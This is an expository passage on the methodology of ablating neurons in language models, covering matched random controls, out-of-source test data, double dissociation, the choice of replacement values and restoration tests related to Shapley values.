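A defender of the argument can reply that engineers designed the chip to run any program, whereas training can shape a neuron to suit particular data. Lesions can also be combined with other evidence. The bed unit of Zhou and colleagues responds to pictures of beds, and removing it harms the recognition of rooms that contain beds. No comparable evidence connects the transistor to Donkey Kong. For the neurons selected for code, one could check whether the text that activates each neuron most matches the predictions that get worse when it is removed. Agreement between the two would be much stronger evidence of a neuron's function than either alone.

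### Controls that strengthen the claim

Random neurons are a weak comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten units most important to a scene lowered accuracy on it by more than 40 percentage points, while removing random units made almost no difference. A stricter comparison uses neurons that are about as active on code as the selected ones but less selective for it. They should also come from the same layer as the selected neurons, because Morcos and colleagues found that ablations did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Removing many such matched sets, one at a time, would also show how much the damage varies by chance.

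Testing on data from another source helps to distinguish neurons needed for coding from those needed for other features of GitHub files, such as copyright notices and comments. Programming exercises without these features would work well, especially if someone ran the pruned model's programs to check their results. If performance fell much less on these exercises, many of the selected neurons would probably be needed for something specific to the original files.

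The reverse task, which keeps performance on code and removes it on general text, provides the other half of a double dissociation. In that direction, some of the scores used to select attention neurons did worse than random deletion, so the evidence for neurons specific to general text is weaker, at least in the attention blocks.

Repeating the test with a second replacement value shows whether setting neurons to zero caused the damage. No replacement value is harmless in every network. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more harm than setting them to zero in image networks, while Pochinkov and colleagues found that it did slightly less harm in Mistral's attention neurons. If performance drops much more on code than on prose with both values, the choice of value is unlikely to explain the difference.

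The last control is to restore deleted neurons a few at a time, which can reveal effects that deletion misses. Restoring all of them would only bring back the original model. In the max(a, b) example, deleting either neuron from the intact model changes nothing, but restoring either one to a model that lacks both brings back the whole ability. With min(a, b), deleting either neuron destroys the ability, and restoring only one has no effect. Doing both tests therefore distinguishes neurons that can replace each other from neurons that only work together. For two neurons, the Shapley value of each is the average of its deletion and restoration effects.
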